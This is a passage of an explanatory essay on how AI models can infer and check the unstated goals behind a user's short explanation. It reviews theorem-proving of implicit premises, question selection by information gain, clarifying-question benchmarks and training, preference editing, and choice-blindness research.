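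Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) present that later version in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. The model analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it and gets more precise feedback about failed steps. The table shows the share of explanations Isabelle accepted, from samples of 100 per dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-4, before repair | GPT-4, after repair | DeepSeek-V3, after repair (2024 method) | DeepSeek-V3, after repair (2025 method) |
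|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, one-sentence explanations | 36% | 84% | 69% | 95% |
| Science questions, usually two sentences | 12% | 55% | 38% | 90% |
| Science questions, up to 16 sentences | 2% | 37% | 31% | 73% |

Before repair, 98% of the longest explanations failed, many because the model made syntax errors when translating them, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a premise was missing. When GPT-4 did the translation for Llama 2, the success rate on everyday scenes rose from 7% to 65%.

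Quan and colleagues also had people check whether GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's repaired explanations were true. The evaluators found factual errors in only one dataset, where about 2% of explanations had them, and most were overgeneralisations. One repair stated that all tetrapods have four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods without limbs. A few other repairs passed Isabelle's check by only rewording the premise and conclusion.

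These results are encouraging for science questions and descriptions of scenes, where the missing premises are facts anyone can judge, such as "a violin is an instrument". If applied to the remark about draft B, the same system would keep revising the premises until the user's goal followed from them, but general knowledge wouldn't show whether the final premises were true of this user.

#### Labelling where each premise came from

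*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full procedure, including the source labels. It checks a model's written reasoning one step at a time. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, a language model looks for a premise that would support it and records whether that premise came from the question, a source document or common sense. A solver then checks the result. In one example, a reasoning step is that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. To support it, the system adds the common-sense premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year.

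If it can't support a step, it reports one of three problems: the step contradicts something established earlier, no suitable premise could be found, or the step could not be translated into logic.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the premises true. The system might list "the sky is purple" as a needed premise, and the logic would still be valid. They therefore have a second model judge each premise. It found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, but only 77% to 81% necessary.

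| Dataset | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is a good sign, though it raised accuracy on biomedical questions by only three percentage points. Most of the reasoning failed the check even though most of the answers were right, so failing is weak evidence of a wrong conclusion.

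For draft B, the system would presumably label the premise "busy people will read the memo" as common sense. A judge model would probably accept the premise, because it is true of most memos. The label is still useful, because a reviewer can see from it that the premise came from neither the user nor a document.

#### Inferring intentions in a game

In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied a theorem prover to the hidden intentions of players in a word game. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". No player is told which role they have. Each describes their word in a sentence without lying, and then they all vote on who the spy is.

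The players were language models. One type guessed the other players' roles before acting. A second type did this and also used Isabelle to check which descriptions fitted its own word. As spies, players with Isabelle won 17.08% of games on average. The improvements that Quan and colleagues report imply that players that only guessed roles won about 13.7%, and players that did neither won about 9.6%.

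The game is much more orderly than a conversation about a memo, because each player has one of two roles, nobody lies, and the correct answer is revealed at the end. The paper's business example is more like goal inference. The head of a company cancels a meeting to sign a takeover deal, and there are reports of talks with another bidder. An adviser infers that the company wants a bidding war and deduces that the buyer should make a slightly better offer with a deadline. But the company might just want more time to examine the deal. The theorem prover can check the step from "they want a bidding war" to the recommended offer, but choosing between the two motives is still a judgement of plausibility.

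### Three valid proofs for draft B

The derivation for "save readers' time" shows the same limitation. In logical notation, with *u* for the user and *b* for draft B, it has three premises:

- PrefersForShortness(*u*, *b*)
- BusyReaders(*b*)
- ∀*x* ∀*d* [PrefersForShortness(*x*, *d*) ∧ BusyReaders(*d*) → WantsToSaveTime(*x*)]

The premise about "busy readers" and the rule together entail WantsToSaveTime(*u*). But if we replace "busy readers" with "a 500-word limit" and change the rule to match, we get an equally valid proof that the user wants to meet the limit. Another replacement proves that the user wants to remove repetition, and any solver would accept all three proofs.

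It would also accept the shortcut described earlier, "if the stated reason is true, then so is the conclusion", even for saving printer ink. The failed proof shows that line 1 isn't enough by itself, so the model has to add something to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that what the model added is true.

#### Deleting a premise

Removing premises one at a time shows which ones the proof needs. The goal no longer follows without line 2 or line 4, but it still follows without line 3, which is the only supplied premise with evidence behind it. A model could therefore add a dozen studies of reading speed to the table without making its guess about this user more likely to be right.

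The goal depends on both assumed lines, so it is less certain than either. If a reviewer gives each line an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64%.

Quan and colleagues automate a version of this test by keeping only the sentences that Isabelle used in the proof. The test is more complicated when two premises are alternatives. If the table also included the premise that the user's manager hates long memos, and a rule connecting this to saving time, the proof might survive the loss of either premise but not both. Deletion also shows only what the written proof depends on, so to find out whether the model's guess depends on line 2, a developer would have to tell the model that nobody busy will read the memo and see whether it still infers the same goal.

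#### Substituting a rival

Replacing an assumed premise with an alternative shows how much the conclusion depends on the model's choice of premise. If the evidence supports "the memo has a 500-word limit" and "busy people will read the memo" equally well, and the two lead to different goals, the model has no good reason to record either goal as known.

Comparing the rivals also shows which facts would help decide between them, in this case whether a word limit exists and who will read the memo. An assistant with access to the submission page could check for a limit. The answer might not decide the question, since a user with a word limit can also care about readers, but it would change the probabilities much more than another sample from the model would.

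Like GOOD's list of possible goals, this test works only if someone thinks of the right alternative. Asking the model for a premise that would make the goal false may help, because it then has to look for a different reason for the same remark.

#### Preferring weaker premises

One premise is weaker than another if it follows from the other but doesn't imply it. The weaker premise is at least as likely to be true. Line 4 is very strong because it covers everyone who has ever preferred a short memo for busy readers. A single person who did so to meet a word limit would make it false. The proof needs only a claim about this user: "If busy people will read this memo, the user prefers draft B in order to save their time." This premise is easier to defend, and it shows that the model is assuming something about what the user was thinking.

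Line 4 would be even more realistic as "most people who prefer short memos for busy readers want to save their time." But then the goal would no longer follow with certainty, and the reviewer would need probabilities like those in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

The preference for weaker premises needs a limit. If a stated reason *S* and a supplied premise *P* together prove a goal *G*, then *P* alone proves "if *S*, then *G*". That conditional is therefore the weakest premise that proves *G* when combined with *S*. The same shortcut works for printer ink. A sensible rule is to prefer the weakest premise that someone could check without already knowing the goal. "Busy people will read the memo" meets that standard, but the conditional doesn't.

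An assistant can also draw a weaker conclusion. "Draft B's shortness counted in its favour" follows from line 1 without added premises, so the assistant could save that and leave the purpose open.

### When the formula differs from the words

A proof is about the formulas, which may not mean what the person said. A model might translate the user's remark as

∀*d* ∀*e* [Shorter(*d*, *e*) → Prefers(*u*, *d*, *e*)]

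The formula means that the user prefers the shorter of any two drafts. The user never said this, but the solver can't detect the error, and everything it derives from the formula will be valid. Such an error is especially harmful in line 1 because a reviewer who sees the label "stated" has little reason to check it.

Mistakes in translating words like "all" and "some" are common. Quan and colleagues tested their system without the step that looks for them. With DeepSeek-V3, Isabelle accepted about as many explanations as it did with the step (96%, 93% and 70% on the three datasets, compared with 95%, 90% and 73%). But people who read a sample of the translated formulas found 6 to 10 percentage points more errors of this type.

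Mathematicians' formulas have the same problem. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) describes a system that translates theorems and their proofs into Lean, another language for checkable proofs. On one benchmark, every final translation passed Lean's checks, but the overall score, which also included a language model's judgement of quality, was 90.27%. On another, 77.96% passed and the overall score was 52.45%.

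Even a published example can contain a mistake. Feng and colleagues say their system would reject the statement that Charlie is "at most 15" as a contradiction. But the formula for the common-sense premise only sets an upper limit of 18 on his age, so he could be 12, and a solver would find no contradiction. The translation omitted the intended lower limit, since someone born in 2005 must be at least 17 in 2023.

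The notation itself loses some information. The graphs in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* don't record tense or distinguish singular from plural, so "I preferred draft B" and "I prefer draft B" have the same graph, even though a user who wrote the first may since have changed their mind.

Several checks can catch errors that an ordinary proof misses:

- **Try to prove a contradiction.** Inconsistent premises entail everything, so a valid proof from them is worthless. Quan and colleagues replace the conclusion with "False" and run the prover again. If it succeeds, the premises conflict. This would expose a table that combined the user's remark with an old note saying that the user never considers length.
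- **Translate the formula back into words.** The same study did this with a rule-based program and compared the results with the original sentences. The average similarity was about 0.79 for everyday scenes but 0.60 for the longest science explanations. A numerical score can miss one crucial word, so a person should read the two versions side by side.
- **Use a separate reviewer.** For a set of formal mathematics problems, *MathAdv* (2026) has both a second language model and a human expert check that each formula matches the intent of the original problem. For a user's remark, only the user is an expert on the intent.

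### Whether it is worth the effort

The formal version takes a lot of model calls to interpret one sentence about a memo. With DeepSeek-V3, the 2025 system needed an average of 9.5 calls to repair an explanation of an everyday scene and 25.3 for the longest science explanations. The older system needed up to 51.6, depending on the model and dataset. Translating sentences into formulas also introduces errors.

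A table of premises with source labels needs only one call and provides much of the benefit. For an argument as short as the one about draft B, a reviewer can see without a solver that the goal depends on lines 2 and 4. Formal checking is more useful when a goal depends on many premises, such as word counts, deadlines and the rules of several submission systems, or when an assistant will act on the goal repeatedly without anyone looking.

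No published study seems to have measured whether reviewers who see such a table catch more wrong goals than reviewers who see only the goal. The table could mislead them, since a neat proof marked "valid" may make a guess look established. Listing the assumed lines first and leaving out any overall verdict might reduce that risk.

Writing out the derivation mainly helps by giving the reviewer something definite to question. The stated goal "The user wants to save readers' time" sounds right and doesn't show where it might be wrong. If the derivation also includes "Assumed: busy people will read the memo," a colleague who knows that the memo is going into an archive can correct the assumption at once. A developer who has never met the user can see what information is missing but can't supply it.

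## Checking an inferred goal with the person

The user who chose draft B probably knows whether the memo has a word limit and who will read it, so the obvious way to test an inferred goal is to ask. A question is useful if people with different goals would answer it differently. "Do you want the memo to be easy to read?" wastes the user's time, because someone who wants to save readers' time, someone with a 500-word limit and someone who dislikes repetition would all say yes.

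### Choosing a question

The earlier example gave the three goals prior probabilities of 0.6 (G1, save readers' time), 0.2 (G2, meet the limit) and 0.2 (G3, remove repetition). The assistant's uncertainty before it asks, measured as entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms), is

H(goal) = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37

The information gain of a question is how much its answer reduces that entropy on average:

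information gain = H(goal) − Σ P(answer) × H(goal | answer)

Suppose the assistant can ask either of two questions, and the user may answer "I don't mind". The first is "Would you prefer 300 words or 480, if neither version is repetitive?" Someone with G1 would choose 300. Someone with G2 or G3 wouldn't mind, because both versions meet the limit and neither is repetitive. The second is "Would you prefer 450 words with repetition or 600 without?" Someone with G1 or G2 would choose 450, and someone with G3 would choose 600.

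| Question | Answer | Goals left | Probability of answer | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 480 words? | 300 | G1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 300 or 480 words? | Don't mind | G2, G3 | 0.4 | 1 bit |
| 450 or 600 words? | 450 | G1, G2 | 0.8 | 0.81 bits |
| 450 or 600 words? | 600 | G3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first question provides 1.37 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.97 bits of information on average, and the second provides 1.37 − 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.72 bits. If the assistant asks the first question, then asks the second only if the goal is still unclear, it identifies the goal in 1.4 questions on average, compared with 1.8 in the reverse order.

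These figures are based on the assumption that people always answer in line with their goals. But many people like short memos whatever their purpose. If a quarter of those with G2 or G3 would choose 300 words anyway, the first question yields only 0.56 bits, and the second is the better choice unless its answers are unreliable too.

The calculation also assumes that the true goal is on the list. Suppose the memo is going to a translator who charges by the word. That user would choose 300 words, the probability of G1 would rise to 1, and the assistant might add a summary that costs the user money. Setting aside a probability of 0.1 for "some other goal" helps only a little. If half the people with other goals would choose 300 words, that answer lowers the 0.1 to about 0.08, which leaves some doubt about G1 but doesn't identify the missing goal.

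Sometimes an answer does reveal the omission. A user filling a 480-word newsletter slot would ask for 480 words, which none of the three goals predicts. The assistant should then look for a new goal instead of treating the answer as a mistake. It can also invite such answers by asking, "300 words, 480, or does something else matter more?"

### Goals that people think are inevitable

People leave some wishes unsaid because they can't imagine them going unmet. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk across the river and through the city centre. If the tourist also wants to see those sights, a metro route will be disappointing even though it reaches the museum.

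Their method looks for *bottlenecks*, states that every route to the goal must pass through. It collects the bottlenecks in each way the person might picture the task, since any of them could be an unstated subgoal. It then checks which of them the system's own plans can include. If one plan can include them all, the system asks nothing. Otherwise it asks yes-or-no questions about individual bottlenecks, choosing the one with the lowest expected cost:

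cost of asking about *s* = C(*s*) + P(*s* is wanted) × V(yes) + P(*s* is not wanted) × V(no)

C(*s*) is the cost of asking the question, and V is the expected cost of the questions still needed after each answer. Tulli and colleagues argue that the system should first ask about any bottleneck that none of its plans can reach, because it can't be sure of satisfying the person until it knows whether they want that one.

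In simulated mazes and similar worlds on a 4×4 grid, this took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. On 8×8 grids it took about 3.2, compared with 11.6 in three of the four worlds. No people took part, and the simulated user always answered correctly.

An assistant can also look for one plan that suits every possible goal for the memo. Deleting the repeated point from draft B would make it quicker to read, keep it under 500 words and remove the repetition. The assistant could make that cut without knowing which goal the user has, and ask only before adding a summary or new detail.

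Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognise a subgoal when someone mentions it, even if they couldn't have listed it. This assumption is reasonable for a landmark but less safe for a motive. Answers can also mislead the system. After receiving answers from a simulated person in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems, models added more goals that the person didn't have.

### Whether models ask when they should

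Asking a question is more useful when the speaker tends to leave out important details. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn this about a speaker and adjust when they ask questions. In its benchmark, Build What I Mean, a model follows written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. An instruction might call for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving the second stack's height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack is also three blocks high.

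Two speakers each give the model 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. The natural inference about the missing detail is always right for "Pragmatic Pia", but right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions from "Literal Lisa". After every attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn which speaker's missing details it can reliably infer.

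In the first experiment, models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, they could instead ask one question per instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The table gives results for incomplete instructions, except that the last row covers all instructions and the question counts include a few questions about complete ones. The confidence figures are estimates from the paper's regression.

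| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the natural inference with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Made the natural inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Confidence with Pia | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.35 |
| Confidence with Lisa | 2.75 | 2.62 | 3.25 |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.50 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0.00 | 12.00 | 9.50 |
| Correct structures, second experiment | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

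All three models were less confident with Lisa, though Claude only slightly. On complete instructions, their confidence stayed above 3.85 with both speakers, so they did not simply treat Lisa as bad at giving instructions.

Under this scoring, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average, and a question followed by a correct structure earns 5, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 0.75. A model that had learned how the speakers behave would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions. Asking about draft B would also be better than guessing, since the most favourable estimate for G1 was 0.71.

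None of the models came close to that pattern, and recognizing that a speaker was unreliable did not lead them to ask well-aimed questions. GPT-5.1's confidence fell the most with Lisa, but it never asked her a question. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every incomplete instruction, and Claude asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

Frequent asking worked less well than accuracy alone suggests. Under the game's scoring rules, the reported averages come to about 225 points per session for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. A builder who never asked, always made the natural inference and placed every block correctly would have scored 240, and one who asked only Lisa would have scored 340. Gemini also got about one structure in seven wrong despite asking about nearly every missing detail, so most of its errors must have had a cause other than failing to ask.

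When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, the models found Pia easier to follow and said that Lisa left out more information, although both left out the same amount. That may be part of the reason the models didn't ask Lisa more often. The speakers differed in whether the missing details could be inferred.

People in an earlier study with the same instructions did adjust how often they asked questions, depending on the speaker. The 40 participants who asked at least one question, half of the sample, asked on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one, a difference of about two questions per 20 instructions. The comparison with models is loose, because participants got no answers and lost no points for asking, and the figures exclude everyone who never asked.

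The totals imply only four question-asking sessions per model, and the confidence ratings came from separate sessions. The small differences between speakers are therefore uncertain, but GPT-5.1's almost complete lack of questions and Gemini's constant questions are large effects.

### Training models to ask

Ordinary preference training may discourage questions. Annotators compare possible next replies, and a question looks incomplete beside a confident answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judged each question by what happened afterwards instead:

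1. Take an ambiguous query and several answers that different people might have wanted, and simulate one user for each answer.
2. Have the model ask a clarifying question, and have each simulated user reply.
3. Let the model answer each user, and score the question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.
4. Train the model to prefer the questions and direct answers with the highest scores. A direct answer wins a tie, which discourages needless questions.

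One study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual queries from Google searches, measuring performance by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 3 scored about 25 when it answered directly, 30.9 when it was trained to ask questions using a standard reward model, and 36.5 when that training used the outcomes of later turns instead. The other two models scored about 4.5 points higher with training based on later turns than with the standard reward model.

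Teaching a model *when* to ask proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, while a version that always asked scored 32.8 and one that never asked scored about 21. In 53.7% of cases, its decision matched people's judgement of whether the query was ambiguous, barely more than the 52.1% for deciding at random.

Some of the benefit of asking may not have come from clearing up ambiguity. Asking a clarifying question every time raised Llama 2's score from about 25 to 38 even on queries with only one answer. GPT-4 played the user in these tests and had the desired answer, so its replies could have contained useful hints, although Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that stated the answer. A person looking up a fact can't give such hints because they don't know the answer. A user explaining a goal is better able to help, since they may know exactly what the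 model has to infer.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to longer conversations by rewarding each reply for its estimated effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. In a study with 201 people, the model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Neither figure measures whether the model understood their goals correctly.

Applying this training to explanations of goals would require data from many people who gave the same short reason but had different goals. The study of people's own goals proposed earlier would produce such data. A question about draft B would score well if the answers led to the right revision both for people with a word limit and for people with busy readers.

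### Letting people edit the inferences

A system can show people what it has inferred and let them correct it, instead of asking an open question. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with preferences inferred from people's choices. They had a language model write reasons why people might choose either option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten named preferences, which for films included emotional depth and humour. After each choice, the system displayed three inferences, such as "You aren't into action intensity."

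They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third saw no inferences, a third could affirm or remove each one, and a third could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers fitted a model of each person's preferences by minimising

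error in predicting choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ is the list of preference strengths the model estimates, and θ̄ is the list implied by the person's responses to the inferences. A larger μ gives those responses more weight relative to the choices. The λ term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

The researchers tested the model by repeatedly leaving out one choice and predicting it from the others. The table shows how many percentage points the responses added to the model's accuracy. The system used the original settings during the experiment, and the researchers selected the tuned settings afterwards using data from other participants.

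| | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, original | Films, tuned | Films, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) |

People's corrections can therefore help predict their later choices, but the gains were modest and depended on how much weight the model gave the corrections. Finding sensible preferences to ask about helped more. Without any corrections, using the ten named preferences instead of ten random directions in the data raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

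Corrections made the most difference when the model had seen few choices, so they may help in a case like draft B, where the assistant has seen only one. But that assistant also starts with an explanation, which the participants in these experiments never gave.

The film results also show why a person's approval of a summary is a poor substitute for testing it. People who could affirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the summary that took their responses into account, even though it predicted their choices no better. Perhaps they recognised their own edits in it. The main results cover accuracy and ratings but not the share of inferences people removed, so we can't tell from them how often the system's first guess was wrong.

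### Testing the inference on new examples

A system can also check its inferences against what the person does next. PREDICT (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this idea for language models. It splits an inferred preference into parts, so that one wrong part doesn't discredit the rest. A language model then compares each part with further examples of the user's behaviour and scores it from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). PREDICT drops any part whose average score is below 0.25 after at least two examples, or three in one of the tasks.

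Suppose PREDICT has inferred that the user wants "short memos without repetition for busy readers", and the user then writes two long memos without any repetition. PREDICT would keep "without repetition" and drop "short". "For busy readers" would probably score about 0, because nothing in the memos supports or contradicts it. PREDICT would drop that part too, since a premise needs some support to stay in the profile.

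Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured performance on a scale from 0, for a system given none of the user's preferences, to 100, for one given all of them. Checking inferred preferences against further examples added 7.0 points in a game about collecting objects, 5.2 in writing emails and 1.6 in writing summaries. Splitting preferences into parts didn't clearly improve the writing, though it made the results more consistent. GPT-4o played the users in the writing tasks, and no people took part.

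More examples help only if the rival goals would lead the person to do different things. Ten more memos of under 500 words would fit "save readers' time" and "meet a 500-word limit" equally well. An assistant could learn more from seeing the person deliberately choose between 300 and 480 words than from all ten memos.

### Agreeing with a reason that wasn't theirs

The main objection to checking an inferred goal with the person is that people may endorse a plausible reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their decision, provides some support for this objection.

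In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most 26% of the switches. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some of those reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

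The same research group found the effect in other settings. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, and noticed no more than a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), a trick questionnaire reversed two of each participant's answers about moral issues, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

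These experiments switched participants' choices rather than their reasons, so they are indirect evidence about confirming goals. Participants also had little cause to suspect a trick, and many of the choices were unimportant to them. As with stated reasons, the danger is greatest for users who only felt that draft B read better.

If everyone answered accurately, "Do you want to save readers' time?" would provide 0.97 bits of information, the same as the choice between 300 and 480 words, because both separate G1 from the other goals. But saving readers' time sounds like a good idea, so people with other goals may also say yes. If 60% of them do, along with 95% of people with G1, a yes raises the probability of G1 only from 0.60 to 0.70, and the question provides only 0.14 bits.

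Confirming a guess may even change what people want. In a later choice-blindness experiment, Johansson and colleagues (2014) had people choose between the same faces again. People who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. A user who agrees that draft B is good for busy readers might likewise start writing for them. The user's later choices would then seem to confirm a guess that was wrong when the assistant made it.

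### Comparing the ways of asking

The methods differ in how easily they lead people to accept a wrong reason and in how much work they require.

| Method | Example | Main risk | Burden on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Why does the length matter?" | The person may invent a reason or leave out something obvious | Has to think and write an answer |
| Confirmation of a goal | "Do you want to save readers' time?" | The person may accept a reason that only sounds right | One word |
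| Confirmation of a fact | "Is there a word limit?" | The fact may be true but irrelevant to the choice | One word, if the person knows |
| New choice | "300 words or 480?" | Something else about the versions may decide it | Has to compare two versions |

An open question is the only one of these checks that can easily reveal a goal the model hasn't thought of. People can still make up plausible reasons without help, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out, but at least the model hasn't suggested one. The person's answer may also be another incomplete explanation. "Because nobody reads long memos" is more informative than "because it is shorter", but the model still can't tell from it whether there is a length limit.

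Asking the person to choose between new options is the best protection against their agreeing with a plausible story, because they don't have to give a reason. Position can still affect their choice, as it did for the shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings, so an assistant should vary the order of the options and keep everything else about them the same. Reading two full memos is also a lot of work for someone who wanted a quick edit. Describing the versions instead takes seconds, but people may be wrong about which one they would prefer once they saw it.

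When an inferred goal depends on a fact, asking about that fact is a good compromise. Most users can say whether there is a word limit without analysing their motives. If there is one, the assistant must respect it even if it wasn't the reason for choosing draft B.

When an assistant uses more than one method, it should ask the open question or offer the new choice before it reveals its own guess. Once the user has read "You want to save readers' time", their later answers are no longer independent of that suggestion. If an edit is small and easy to undo, even one question may be too many, so the assistant can make the change and say what it assumed. It is reasonable to take a minute of the user's time before saving a goal that will shape every future memo.
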